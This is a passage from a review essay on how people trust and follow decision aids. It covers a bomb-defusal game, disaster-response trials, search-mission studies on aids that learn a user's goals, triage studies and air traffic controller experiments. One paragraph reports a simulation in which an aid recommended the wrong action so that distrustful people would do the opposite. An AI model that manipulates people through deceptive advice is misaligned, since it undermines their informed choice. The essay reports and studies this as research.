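In *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) studied an online game in which players faced a similar choice, between defusing a bomb alone and calling for help, and also received advice. They recruited 247 people and analysed data from 214. Each game had up to 12 bombs and a time limit. Before each choice, players saw the bomb's type, the distance to their teammates and the time remaining.

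Calling teammates for help added a delay proportional to their travel distance. With the most difficult type of bomb, a player who acted alone took one hour of game time and earned the team 10 points. Calling for help earned 30 points but took an hour plus the teammates' travel time. If every bomb were of this type and time were sure to run out, calling would earn more points per hour as long as the extra delay was under two hours. If there were time to spare for all 12 bombs, calling would be better however far away the teammates were. The game did not display the exact delay, so players had to learn it from experience.

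The aid was a small system built for this game, unlike today's general-purpose AI models. One part had learned a good strategy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. Another part modelled the individual player, using past choices to estimate which of the three pieces of information the player was taking into account. When the aid predicted with high confidence that the player would depart from the good strategy, it recommended the better action and gave a reason. The reason was a factor that affected the recommendation but that the player seemed to be overlooking. For instance, the aid might suggest acting alone because waiting for help would leave less time for other bombs.

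Li and colleagues assigned players to four groups. The first received this personalised advice, the second received recommendations, with reasons, at random moments, the third received only general strategy tips, and the fourth received nothing. In the first two groups, advice appeared in 9.5% of rounds, or at most about ten recommendations per person over the nine games that counted.

| Group | Followed the recommendation | Later took the stated factor into account |
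|---|---|---|
| Personalised advice | 86.9% | 48.1% |
| Advice at random moments | 90.1% | 22.7% |

Some players in the second group were probably going to do what the aid recommended anyway, as Li and colleagues point out, so their slightly higher compliance does not mean that they trusted it more. The personalised version gave advice only when its model predicted that the player would do something else. That model correctly predicted 86.4% of choices among players who received no advice. If it was about as accurate here, players would have chosen the recommended action without advice only about 14% of the time, so the advice changed a large majority of these decisions.

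Players who received personalised advice also scored significantly higher than each of the other three groups, although a different group had the highest compliance. To be useful, advice had to be well timed and give a reason that players could apply in later rounds. But the gap in the last column of the table may exaggerate this benefit, because players who received advice at random moments may already have been considering the factor that the aid mentioned.

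The recommendations already took into account the time teammates needed to arrive, so players did not have to correct for distance themselves, which may have helped keep compliance high. We can learn little about trust itself from the game, because Li and colleagues did not ask players whether they trusted the aid or test how they responded to deliberately bad advice. Players also called for help from their teammates in general, so they could not favour one over another.

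### Recommendations about whom to join

No published experiment appears to have varied travel distance and the identity of the teammate independently while an aid recommended whom to call. The closest is a 2014 field trial by Jiang, Fischer and colleagues, reported in *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams*. Sixteen people played an outdoor game in which they carried virtual casualties and supplies to safety before a virtual radioactive cloud reached them. Each target required two players with particular roles, such as a medic and a soldier. A planning program sent instructions to their phones on whom to join, which target to collect and roughly where it was. Players could accept or reject each instruction.

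| What the instruction required | Instructions | Followed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying with the current partner for a new task | 23 | 21 | 91% |
| Joining a new partner after finishing a task | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Interrupting a task already under way | 18 | 4 | 22% |

Compliance was lowest when the proposed partner was far away. Players followed one of the 17 instructions to join a distant player, rejected 11 and did not respond to five. They followed 29 of the other 34 instructions, or 85%. The same program produced all the instructions, so general distrust of it cannot easily explain such a large difference.

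Distance may not be the full explanation either. Of the 11 rejected instructions, 10 also interrupted a task, and most interruptions required players to leave a partner. A player who refused may have wanted to avoid a long run, finish the job or stay with their partner, and the trial did not vary these factors separately. The program was already meant to keep travel short, but it planned for the whole team and could still send one player on a long run. The message on the phone did not explain why.

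The videos also show that a player who does not follow a recommendation may not have rejected it. One player was told to join someone who was out of sight. She had just turned down another offer to follow an earlier instruction. She walked back and forth as though looking for her new partner, but did not leave the group until another player pointed out that the partner was asking for her. By the time the two met, about two minutes later, the program had given the partner a different task. She seems to have wanted to carry out the instruction, but a log would record only that she had not done so.

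Some refusals may have led to distrust. After the program tried to interrupt one team's task, its members agreed to ignore all further instructions. A team that first overrides an aid because it wants to finish a job can end up rejecting the aid itself. Players did not follow human advice more often, carrying out only 5 of 16 directions about tasks and partners from the people at headquarters. These directions came in different circumstances, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

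Later versions of the game changed how people received the advice. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2016), in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, let headquarters check and edit the proposed pairings before players saw them, and found that the coordinators and the program usually worked together successfully. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, found that teams completed more tasks when they could request plans from the program than when people did all the planning.

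A different solution was to make recommendations that players were more likely to accept. In *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues noted that players in their earlier trials had rejected advice only when it would have split up a team or paired someone with a more distant player. They trained a new planner on those rejections and gave it a penalty for each rejection it predicted. In a pilot with eight people, players rejected none of its plans and completed 80% of the tasks in 17 minutes. Eight other people, using a planner that simply made a new plan after each rejection, rejected eight plans and completed 75% of the tasks in 19 minutes.

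The new planner tended to keep existing teams together. If players had mainly doubted the planner's competence, this would probably have prevented few rejections. But Wu and colleagues ran each planner only once, with different people, and do not consider the comparison statistically conclusive.

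## A search mission in which people weigh time against safety

Wu and colleagues' planner learned which plans players would reject, but it did not estimate what each player was trying to achieve. A University of Michigan team tried to estimate those goals in a game where two people can agree about the danger and still have good reason to act differently. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes a first experiment with 12 engineering students. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), by the same four researchers, describes two larger experiments, with 30 and 24 students.

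Participants played a soldier who searched 40 sites in a town for gunmen, one at a time. At each site, a drone scanned the building and reported the chance of a threat, and a decision aid recommended either sending in an armoured robot first or entering directly. The robot kept the soldier safe but took about 15 seconds to deploy, so sending it to every site would use 10 minutes of a 25-minute mission. A soldier who met a gunman without the robot lost 5 points of health. The researchers asked participants to finish quickly and to limit harm to the soldier, but left them to decide how much time a point of health was worth.

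After each site the clock stopped, and participants rated their trust in the aid's recommendations on a slider from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the researchers told them that the drone only measured the threat and that a separate agent gave the advice. A participant could therefore give a low rating without doubting the threat estimate.

### One threat estimate, two sound decisions

Both papers describe what a person or an aid wants with a reward function, which scores each outcome by its cost in health and time:

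reward = −(w × h) − ((1 − w) × c)

- w is the weight on health, from 0 to 1, which leaves 1 − w as the weight on time;
- h is the health cost, which is zero unless the soldier meets a threat without the robot;
- c is the time cost, which is zero unless the soldier sends the robot.

The person and the aid each have their own w. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated the mission on a computer and set each cost at 10 whenever it occurred.

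Suppose the drone reports a 60% chance of a threat, and two invented participants, Ana and Ben, both believe it. Ana cares mostly about health (w = 0.8), and Ben cares mostly about time (w = 0.4).

| Action | Ana's expected reward | Ben's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enter directly | −0.8 × 10 × 0.6 = −4.8 | −0.4 × 10 × 0.6 = −2.4 |
| Send the robot | −0.2 × 10 = −2.0 | −0.6 × 10 = −6.0 |
| Best action | Send the robot | Enter directly |

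At this site, anyone with a w above 0.625 should send the robot, and anyone with a lower w should enter directly. If the aid recommends the robot and Ben goes in without it, his override is preference-driven. Under the choice rule, he and Ana agree on the chance of success and differ only in what they count as a loss.

### Trust after each site

The aid also keeps a running estimate of the person's trust, using a model from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It treats trust as an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution, a family of curves that two numbers, α and β, define. Its average is the predicted trust:

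predicted trust = α ÷ (α + β)

α stands for the person's good experiences with the aid and β for the bad ones. Each success adds v^s to α, and each failure adds v^f to β. These amounts and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person, so the aid fits them to the person's own ratings. For most people, a failure counts for more than a success. In data from 39 people who monitored simulated drones, the model's typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1.

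Advice about a trade-off is not plainly right or wrong in the way a drone's threat detection is, so *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) defines success by reward. Advice succeeds if following it would have brought a higher reward than the alternative, judged once the person knows what was inside the building. (The 2023 papers also count a tie as a success.) With 45 people who each searched 100 houses, the typical error was 0.127. It was larger for a group whose trust swung rapidly, whom the researchers called oscillators.

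Suppose the aid tells both Ana and Ben to enter directly, and a gunman is inside. Under Ana's weights, entering gives a loss of 8 and sending the robot would have given a loss of 2, so the advice counts as a failure. Under Ben's weights, the losses are 4 and 6, so the advice counts as a success even though the soldier was hurt. Suppose both start with α = 60 and β = 40, a trust of 0.60. With v^s = 20 and v^f = 50, which Guo and Yang use in an illustration, Ben's trust rises to 80 ÷ 120 = 0.67 and Ana's falls to 60 ÷ 150 = 0.40.

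Ana and Ben saw the same advice and the same result, so the difference between them comes entirely from their goals. This fits Lee and See's definition, in which trust concerns whether an aid will help people reach *their* goals. But it also means researchers can't tell from a low rating whether a person thinks the aid works poorly or serves the wrong goal.

Over many sites, predicted trust settles at r × v^s ÷ (r × v^s + (1 − r) × v^f), where r is the share of cases in which the aid succeeds. With the same invented values, predicted trust in an aid that succeeds 80% of the time settles at about 0.62. It would match the success rate only if successes and failures counted equally.

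### Working out a person's goals from their choices

To learn from what people do, the aid needs a model of when they follow advice. The researchers assume that a person follows it automatically with a probability equal to their trust, t, and otherwise decides for themselves:

chance of following = t + (1 − t) × q

In this formula q is the chance that the person, deciding alone, would pick the recommended action anyway. It depends on the expected reward of the recommended action, E₁, and of the other action, E₂:

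q = exp(κE₁) ÷ (exp(κE₁) + exp(κE₂))

The number κ (kappa) measures how reliably a person picks the better option. When κ is zero, they choose at random, and when it is high, they almost never make a mistake. The simulation sets κ to 1.

If Ana and Ben both have a trust of 0.6 and the aid recommends entering directly at the 60% site, q is 0.06 for Ana and 0.97 for Ben. Ana will follow the advice 62% of the time and Ben 99% of the time, even though they trust the aid equally.

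This model implies that a person who trusts an aid completely (a trust of 1) always follows its advice, whatever their goals, which is hard to accept. In the model, differences in goals reduce compliance only when trust starts below 1 or after disappointing results have lowered it.

The aid then reasons backwards from choices to goals, a technique called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It gives every possible value of w a probability, and after each choice it updates all of them:

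new belief in w ∝ chance of this choice if w is correct × old belief in w

The formula uses the sign ∝, meaning "in proportion to", because the aid rescales the results to add up to 1. Its estimate of the person's weight is the average of the updated beliefs.

Suppose the aid initially gives a 50% probability to each of two values of w, 0.8 and 0.4. It recommends entering the 60% site directly, but the person sends the robot instead. The model gives this override a probability of 0.377 if w is 0.8 and 0.011 if w is 0.4, so the aid's probability that w is 0.8 rises to 97%. If the person had followed the advice, that probability would have fallen only to 39%. Overrides reveal more about a person's goals because someone who complies may simply be deferring to the aid.

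The inference can go wrong when people doubt the threat estimate. Someone with a w of 0.6 should enter directly if the risk is 60%, but should send the robot if they suspect the risk is 90%. The aid would infer from this choice that they care more about health than they do. The aid also had background information about the sites that participants never saw, which gave them another reason to disagree with it. Participants stated their preference between health and time on a slider before each mission, but neither 2023 paper reports how closely the learned weights matched these statements.

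### Three strategies

The aid plans its advice with a Markov decision process, the kind of model that Kirlik used for his helicopter crews. Because the person's trust is part of the model, the aid considers how each recommendation will affect both the current site and the person's willingness to listen later. The researchers compared three versions:

- The non-learner assumes that the person shares its own weights.
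- The non-adaptive learner estimates the person's weights and uses them to predict trust and behaviour, but still pursues its own weights.
- The adaptive learner estimates the person's weights and adopts them.

An aid that predicts people's behaviour without sharing their goals could try to manipulate them. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated people who do the opposite of what an aid recommends when they distrust it. The aid's best strategy was sometimes to recommend the wrong action so that a distrustful person would take the right one. Rewarding the aid for gaining trust corrected this. In the first Michigan experiment, Bhat and colleagues dropped that reward, arguing that their model of behaviour removes the problem as long as the aid and the person share goals. That argument doesn't cover the non-adaptive learner, whose goals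 may differ from the person's.

### What adapting changed

Each participant completed three missions, one with each version, without knowing which was which. The order varied between participants.

The 12 students in the first experiment rated the adaptive learner highest on a nine-question trust survey after the mission, significantly above the non-learner (p = 0.001) and the non-adaptive learner (p = 0.014). They also agreed with it significantly more often than with either of the others. In the ratings taken during the mission, average trust differed significantly only between the adaptive learner and the non-learner (p = 0.044). The paper gives the averages only as charts. It includes no results for workload or performance, although its conclusion mentions an improvement in performance.

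The two larger experiments differed in the aid's starting assumptions about the weights. In Experiment 1, with 30 students, the aid started with an estimate of typical weights that the researchers had calculated from the 2022 data, which gave more weight to health. In Experiment 2, with 24 students, it started by treating every weight as equally likely.

| Average per mission | Exp. 1: non-learner | Exp. 1: non-adaptive | Exp. 1: adaptive | Exp. 2: non-learner | Exp. 2: non-adaptive | Exp. 2: adaptive |
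|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0–100) | 73 | 71 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 65 |
| Trust after the last site (0–100) | 81 | 76 | 76 | 33 | 35 | 64 |
| Trust survey (0–100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Agreement with the advice | 90% | 88% | 90% | 70% | 72% | 89% |
| Intention to rely on the aid (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload (0–100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
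| Performance score | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

In Experiment 1, adapting made almost no difference. The only significant result was that participants were less inclined to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the aid had little left to learn, and that its small adjustments may have made it seem unpredictable.

In Experiment 2, every difference except the one in performance was significant overall. Trust during the mission was 65 with the adaptive learner, against 42 and 45 with the other versions, and workload was lower. However, the other versions may have been weak comparisons. In the 12-student experiment, and presumably here too, they took their weights from the same blank starting estimate, which averages 0.5. Under the simulation's penalties, an aid with that weight loses 5 by sending the robot and at most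 5 by entering directly, so it has no reason to recommend the robot unless a threat is certain. If the experiment's penalties were similar, participants were comparing the adaptive learner with aids that kept recommending they enter sites unprotected, when 23 of the town's 40 sites contained gunmen.

Trust was 73 for the non-learner with a good default and 65 for the adaptive learner that started without one, though this comparison is rough because the two experiments involved different people. Where designers know what most users want, building that in may increase trust as much as learning each person's goals.

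There is also less evidence than the number of papers suggests. The 2024 chapter reports the same 24 participants as Experiment 2, with identical figures. The first experiment used the same design, and the team was still collecting data when it wrote the paper, so those 12 students may also be among the 24.

### Agreement without better decisions

An aid that uses a person's own weights tends to recommend what that person would have done anyway. People may then trust it more and agree with it more often without deciding any better. This appears to have happened in Experiment 2. In the 2024 chapter, Bhat and colleagues report that participants made very similar choices under all three strategies, probably because the screen already showed them the threat level and the search times. Agreement rose from about 28 sites to 36 because the aid's advice changed. In the bomb-disposal game, by contrast,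 following the personalised advice usually meant changing a decision.

The performance score can't show whether the decisions improved. It combines the percentages of health and time left at the end, using the weights that each participant stated beforehand. A mission that ends with 60% of the health and 30% of the time left scores 54 with Ana's weights and 42 with Ben's. The score therefore measures success by the participant's own standards, not whether those standards suited the mission. On average, it was 5.7 points higher with the adaptive learner than with the non-learner in Experiment 2 and 5.7 points lower in Experiment 1, and neither difference was significant. Yet the University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), a news article about the study, reports that adapting improved team performance. The participants' own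 impression of how well they had done did improve in Experiment 2.

One could reply that lower workload and frustration are valuable in themselves, particularly when time is short. An aid can also adopt someone's goals without copying their choices. In their paper on the two larger experiments, Bhat and colleagues cite simulations by Milli and colleagues in which a robot served irrational people better by following its estimate of what they wanted than by obeying their orders. An aid that knew more than Ana about the threats could pursue her goals and still recommend something she would not have chosen. The aid had little opportunity to do this in the search mission because participants already had most of the information they needed.

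In the 2024 chapter, Bhat and colleagues point out that a person's values may not be the best ones for the task, and they warn against an aid fully adopting the values of someone extremely averse to risk. In their simulation, such a person loses trust even in an aid with the same values, because the aid plans for likely outcomes while the person judges it by the actual outcome.

Suppose someone has a w of 0.95 and each site has a 30% chance of a threat. Sending the robot carries a penalty of 0.5, and entering directly carries an average penalty of 2.85, so the aid rightly recommends the robot every time. But 70% of the sites are empty, and there the advice counts as a failure because entering directly would have carried no penalty. With the values of v^s and v^f used earlier, trust would settle at about 0.15. Bhat and colleagues propose looking for a middle ground between adopting a person's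 values completely and ignoring them, but they did not test one. In their simulation, differences in values also seemed to reduce trust only slightly when threats were rare.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a theoretical paper, adds that people deciding whether to delegate to an AI should weigh shared values against the AI's accuracy and the range of actions open to it. In a particular context, delegating can be the best choice even when the AI's values differ considerably from the person's. In the search mission, an aid that uses Ana's weights but has only the 60% risk to go on will always recommend the robot, so she loses 2 per site. An aid with a w of 0.6 doesn't share her weights, but if it can detect whether a gunman is inside, it will recommend the robot only when there is one, which reduces her average loss to 1.2.

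Goals can also change during a mission. The University of Michigan article notes that the method assumes fixed preferences, although people may take more risks when little time is left. If Ana's w dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 near the end, she should start entering 60% sites directly, but an aid that had tracked her choices at 30 sites would probably keep recommending the robot. The aid would also have to distinguish a real change of mind from an inconsistent choice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues raise this problem for moral preferences. They argue that an AI should account for legitimate changes in a person's moral reasoning without following every change.

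### Shared priorities in medical triage and everyday advice

Later research has used today's AI models and more realistic decisions to test the link between shared goals and trust. The US military research agency DARPA runs a programme, In the Moment, that studies whether people are more willing to hand over decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. It focuses on triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first, in cases where experts disagree and no answer is clearly right.

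In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues analysed responses from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They first measured priorities such as how far each person favoured casualties from their own unit. Participants then rated their trust in AI decision-makers that matched these priorities to different degrees. Participants trusted closer matches more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so matching accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Matching had a clearer effect on choices between two AIs, where participants willing to delegate picked the one that matched them over a standard version 85% of the time.

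*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a pilot study with 263 civilians. When an AI made the same triage decision as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Explanations increased trust most when the participant already agreed with the AI, which suggests that they strengthened trust without creating it. Neither study measured whether people made better treatment decisions when they worked with an AI that decided as they did. British and American researchers ran further trials with military medics in October 2025, but *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the March 2026 announcement from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, gave no results.

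People do not always prefer an adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion that would leave less time for one's children. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and based its reasons on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons that mattered less to the person, and the third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite. When participants chose which adviser to ask, they picked the third 40% of the time, significantly more often than either of the others.

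These dilemmas involved no time pressure, and someone with time to think may want to hear the case against their first choice. The preference also weakened when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, as they shifted towards the adviser that shared both their values and their decision. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices when they would only consult one, but in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf.

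## Advice that differs from a person's own solution: perceptual estimates and air traffic control

In the search mission, the person and the aid had different goals, but a person and an aid can also disagree about how to reach a goal they share. People often have their own answer before a recommendation arrives, and their response may depend on the advice distance, which is the gap between the two answers. If a rescuer guesses that 40 people are in a building and the aid estimates 60, the advice distance is 20 people, whatever the travel distance to the building.

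### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If the rescuer changes the guess from 40 to 45 after seeing the aid's 60, the weight of advice is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. Studies of this kind typically find an average of about 0.3, so people tend to favour their own judgement (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*).

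An average weight can hide how people use advice. Someone who ignores 70% of recommendations and adopts the other 30% in full has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. The measure is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the two are 2 points apart, a 1-point slip of the mouse changes the weight by 0.5, and if they are identical, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

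Weight of advice measures a person's trust in the aid only relative to their trust in themselves, as Love and colleagues acknowledge. The rescuer may have given the advice a weight of 0.25 because they had a low opinion of the aid, or because they had just counted the people going in and trusted their own estimate.

### Whether people discount distant advice

Love and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate how much of a display was blue and how much was orange. Participants marked their estimate on a slider, saw a recommendation on a second slider and answered again. They were then shown the true proportion, so they could learn how accurate their own estimates and the recommendations were. The recommendations were accurate at first, became much worse for 20 trials and then recovered.

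| Phase | Average error of first answer | Average error of advice | Average error of final answer | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Inaccurate advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accurate advice again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

(Errors are in percentage points.)

Participants relied less on the advice when it became worse, and their reliance did not fully recover when the advice improved again. A rough calculation, assuming that participants' errors followed a bell curve and were unrelated to the errors in the advice, suggests that the most accurate mixture would have given the advice a weight of about 0.95 in the first phase, 0.29 in the second and 0.94 in the third. By this standard, participants weighted the advice about right when it was bad but far too little when it was good.

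Love and colleagues compared three ways that the distance between the advice and a person's own answer might affect how far the person moves toward the advice. A person might move the same share of the distance however far away the advice is. A person who doubts the aid when it disagrees strongly would move a smaller share as the distance grows, and one who doubts themselves would move a larger share. The researchers modelled these patterns by making the move proportional to the distance, its square root or its square, respectively. In the invented example below, all three people move 2 points when the advice is 4 points away.

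| Response to distant advice | Move when advice is 8 points away | Weight of advice at 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of the way | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Doubts the aid | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| Doubts themselves | 8.0 | 1.00 |

The researchers identified the best-fitting pattern for each participant in each phase. They focused on the two phases with accurate advice, because the middle phase had fewer trials and was harder to classify. The pattern of moving a constant share was the best fit for 63 of the 89 participants in the first phase and 50 in the last. It was the best fit for 77 people in at least one of these phases and 36 in both. Four people fitted the self-doubt pattern in both phases, and nobody consistently fitted the pattern of doubting the aid.

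The paper's title calls this "simple averaging", but the average is weighted, and the weight differs from person to person and changes with the aid's accuracy. Most participants did not seem to treat a large disagreement as a reason to dismiss the advice.

The result may depend on how good the advice was. In the two phases the researchers relied on, every recommendation was within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, so a large gap between the advice and a participant's estimate nearly always meant that the participant had made a mistake. Participants saw the correct answer after each trial, so they had good reason to keep using the advice when it differed from their own estimates. People who do not know an aid's record may respond differently.

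The first trial with inaccurate advice is a better test of surprise, because participants had not yet seen any sign that the aid had become worse. The average weight on that trial was 0.50, down from 0.59 on the trial before. This drop was barely significant (p = 0.034), and a second test gave almost no evidence either way. Most of the loss of reliance therefore seems to have come after people saw the errors.

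Love and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, people gave more weight to advice close to their own estimate, in another they gave more weight to distant advice, and the third found no effect of distance. Love and colleagues suggest that each experiment may have mixed people with different habits, so the average reflected whichever habit was most common. In their own study, participants made about 100 judgements of the same kind with no deadline, and the researchers caution that the finding may not extend to more varied work.

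### The map game

Emergency teams seldom have time to write down a first answer before reading the advice. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) used a measure of reliance that does not require a first answer. Players searched for oil on a map of 32 by 32 cells by clicking on 25 cells, one at a time. Each click revealed how much oil the cell held, up to 100 points, and drilling in a forest cell carried a cost. Before each click, the aid highlighted a recommended cell. The researchers treated a shorter distance between that cell and the one the player chose as a sign of greater reliance.

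The aid was a simple statistical model trained on 20 test drillings. The most accurate version recommended cells it predicted would be among the richest fifth. The researchers made two less accurate versions by shifting these recommendations at random, usually by a little in the medium-accuracy version and usually by more in the low-accuracy one. 435 people played three maps each with the aid, and another 27 played without it.

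| Accuracy of the aid | Median points per click: aid alone | Median points per click: player with aid |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 33 | 70 |
| Medium | 48 | 75 |
| High | 74 | 77 |

Players clicked closer to the recommended cell when the aid was more accurate. With the least accurate version, the average distance after the first click was close to the about 17 cells expected between two random points. Solans and colleagues conclude that players mostly ignored this version and that people largely matched their reliance to the aid's accuracy.

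The distances alone are weak evidence for this conclusion. A good aid recommends cells in rich areas, and a good player heads for the same areas, so their choices will be close together even if the player never looks at the advice. Random shifts move the recommendations away from those areas and increase the distance. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, so they could check this by measuring how far the 27 unaided players clicked from the cells the aid would have recommended. The scores are better evidence that people used the advice, because players with the aid did better than those without it on all three maps.

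A player could also have good reason to avoid the recommended cell. Once players had found a rich area, clicking nearby usually scored high, while clicking far away often scored low. A player who kept drilling in a rich corner might have believed that the recommended cell across the map was good too.

In some games the aid did not account for the cost of drilling in forest, and the researchers told players about this. A player who moved from a recommended forest cell to the desert cell beside it would be correcting for the omission while still using most of the aid's advice. A yes-or-no record would count this move as an override, but the distance measure counts it as high reliance.

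Players took an average of 37 seconds per map without the aid and 55 seconds with it, or about 0.7 seconds more per click. With the aid, the median score per click rose from 80 to 88 on the easy map, from 66 to 71 on the medium one and from 61 to 62 on the hard one. Over 25 clicks, the gains total roughly 200, 125 and 25 points. The game had no penalty for delay, but if the aid added 18 seconds on every map, a penalty of about 11 points per second would have cancelled the gain on the easy map, 7 on the medium one and 1.4 on the hard one.

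Players' stated opinions of the aid varied less than their clicks. In a survey at the end, most gave it an acceptance score between 20 and 30 out of 40, and the median scores for the three levels of accuracy were less than 5 points apart.

### Air traffic controllers and their own solutions

The participants in both these experiments were doing unfamiliar tasks. Experts are more likely to have a settled way of working, and a safe recommendation can still differ from it. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) first reported an experiment on this problem in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*. They use the term "strategic conformance" for the match between an aid's apparent way of solving problems and its user's.

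Westin (2017) gives a fuller account in *Strategic Conformance*. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees near the end of their training, first worked on simulated traffic without an aid. In each two-minute scenario, two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other, and the controller had to change the direction or speed of at least one. Each controller faced four such conflicts, four times each. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the points on it so that nobody would notice the repetition.

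Two weeks later, the controllers returned to the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated aid. In fact, half of the recommendations were replays of the controller's own earlier solution, and half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently. All the recommendations were workable, and controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one in a simulation that ran at four times normal speed. No controller reported recognising their own solutions.

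| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

Controllers accepted 337 of the 512 recommendations. Acceptance (p = 0.005) and overall response time (p = 0.007) both differed significantly between controllers' own solutions and their colleagues'. Controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in busy traffic, compared with 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that controllers may not have fully evaluated the advice under time pressure. Gall and Stanton's players accepted a smaller share when they were busy, but they had far more recommendations to answer.

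Controllers rejected 64 (25%) of the 256 recommendations that replayed their own solutions. (TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61.) The researchers considered this the most striking result because the controllers were in effect disagreeing with themselves.

### Style, inconsistency and suspicion of the source

Personal style is the most obvious explanation for the 18-percentage-point gap between controllers' own solutions and their colleagues'. General suspicion of automation can't easily explain it, because the controllers thought all the recommendations came from the same system.

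However, part of the gap could reflect the quality of the solutions. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers turn one aircraft to the right and four slow the other one down. The 12 will see the popular solution as their own and the unpopular one as a colleague's, and the four will see the reverse. The popular solution will then make up three quarters of the "own" recommendations and one quarter of the colleagues' recommendations. If it is the better solution, controllers will accept more of the "own" recommendations even if they have no personal style. This is a real possibility, because in one of the four conflicts, controllers steered the same aircraft in nearly three quarters of their solutions.

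The best-supported explanation for the rejected replays is that controllers did not always solve the same conflict in the same way. Westin re-examined the solutions they had produced without advice and counted a controller as consistent if at least three of the four attempts at a conflict matched. In one conflict, all 16 controllers consistently sent the same aircraft through first. In another, only seven were consistent about which aircraft went first, and just one consistently gave the same detailed instructions. The controllers produced 32 different detailed solutions to that conflict in 63 attempts.

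A replay could therefore differ from what the controller would have done on the day they saw it. Suppose a controller turned an aircraft 20 degrees in the first session but would now turn it 30. The researchers would record an advice distance of zero, although the controller would see a gap of 10 degrees. Controllers may also have learned from their first attempts and decided that some of them were poor. People took longer to reject a colleague's solution than their own, although a larger mismatch should have been easier to spot. Westin explains this with a similar argument, that some of the rejected replays may have been worse matches than the colleagues' solutions.

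In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, directly tested whether suspicion of the source affects acceptance. They told five experienced Swedish controllers that some recommendations came from another controller and others from automation, although the solutions were the same. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, which left little room for the label to affect acceptance. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

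The label did affect the controllers' opinions a little. On scales comparing the two sources, they rated the human adviser as slightly safer and more efficient, and more clearly as closer to their own way of working. The solutions were identical, so the advice itself cannot explain this preference. With only five controllers, the researchers did not test whether the preference was more than chance.

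In the same project, nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 recommendations in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference that was not significant. A more informative display did not change acceptance either, though trainees who had it tended to use speed changes more. A controller's own solution may therefore depend partly on the display.

Westin and colleagues conclude that individual variability could account for the 25% of replays that controllers rejected. They also say they may have defined a controller's style by the wrong features. Suspicion of automation may also have contributed. The Irish experiment couldn't test this because it had no recommendations labelled as human, and the Swedish one was too small to rule it out. An experimenter could separate the causes by asking controllers for a solution immediately before showing them the advice, as Love and colleagues did,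 and then varying the label. However, asking first would take time and might make controllers more attached to their own answers.

### Personal and optimised advice

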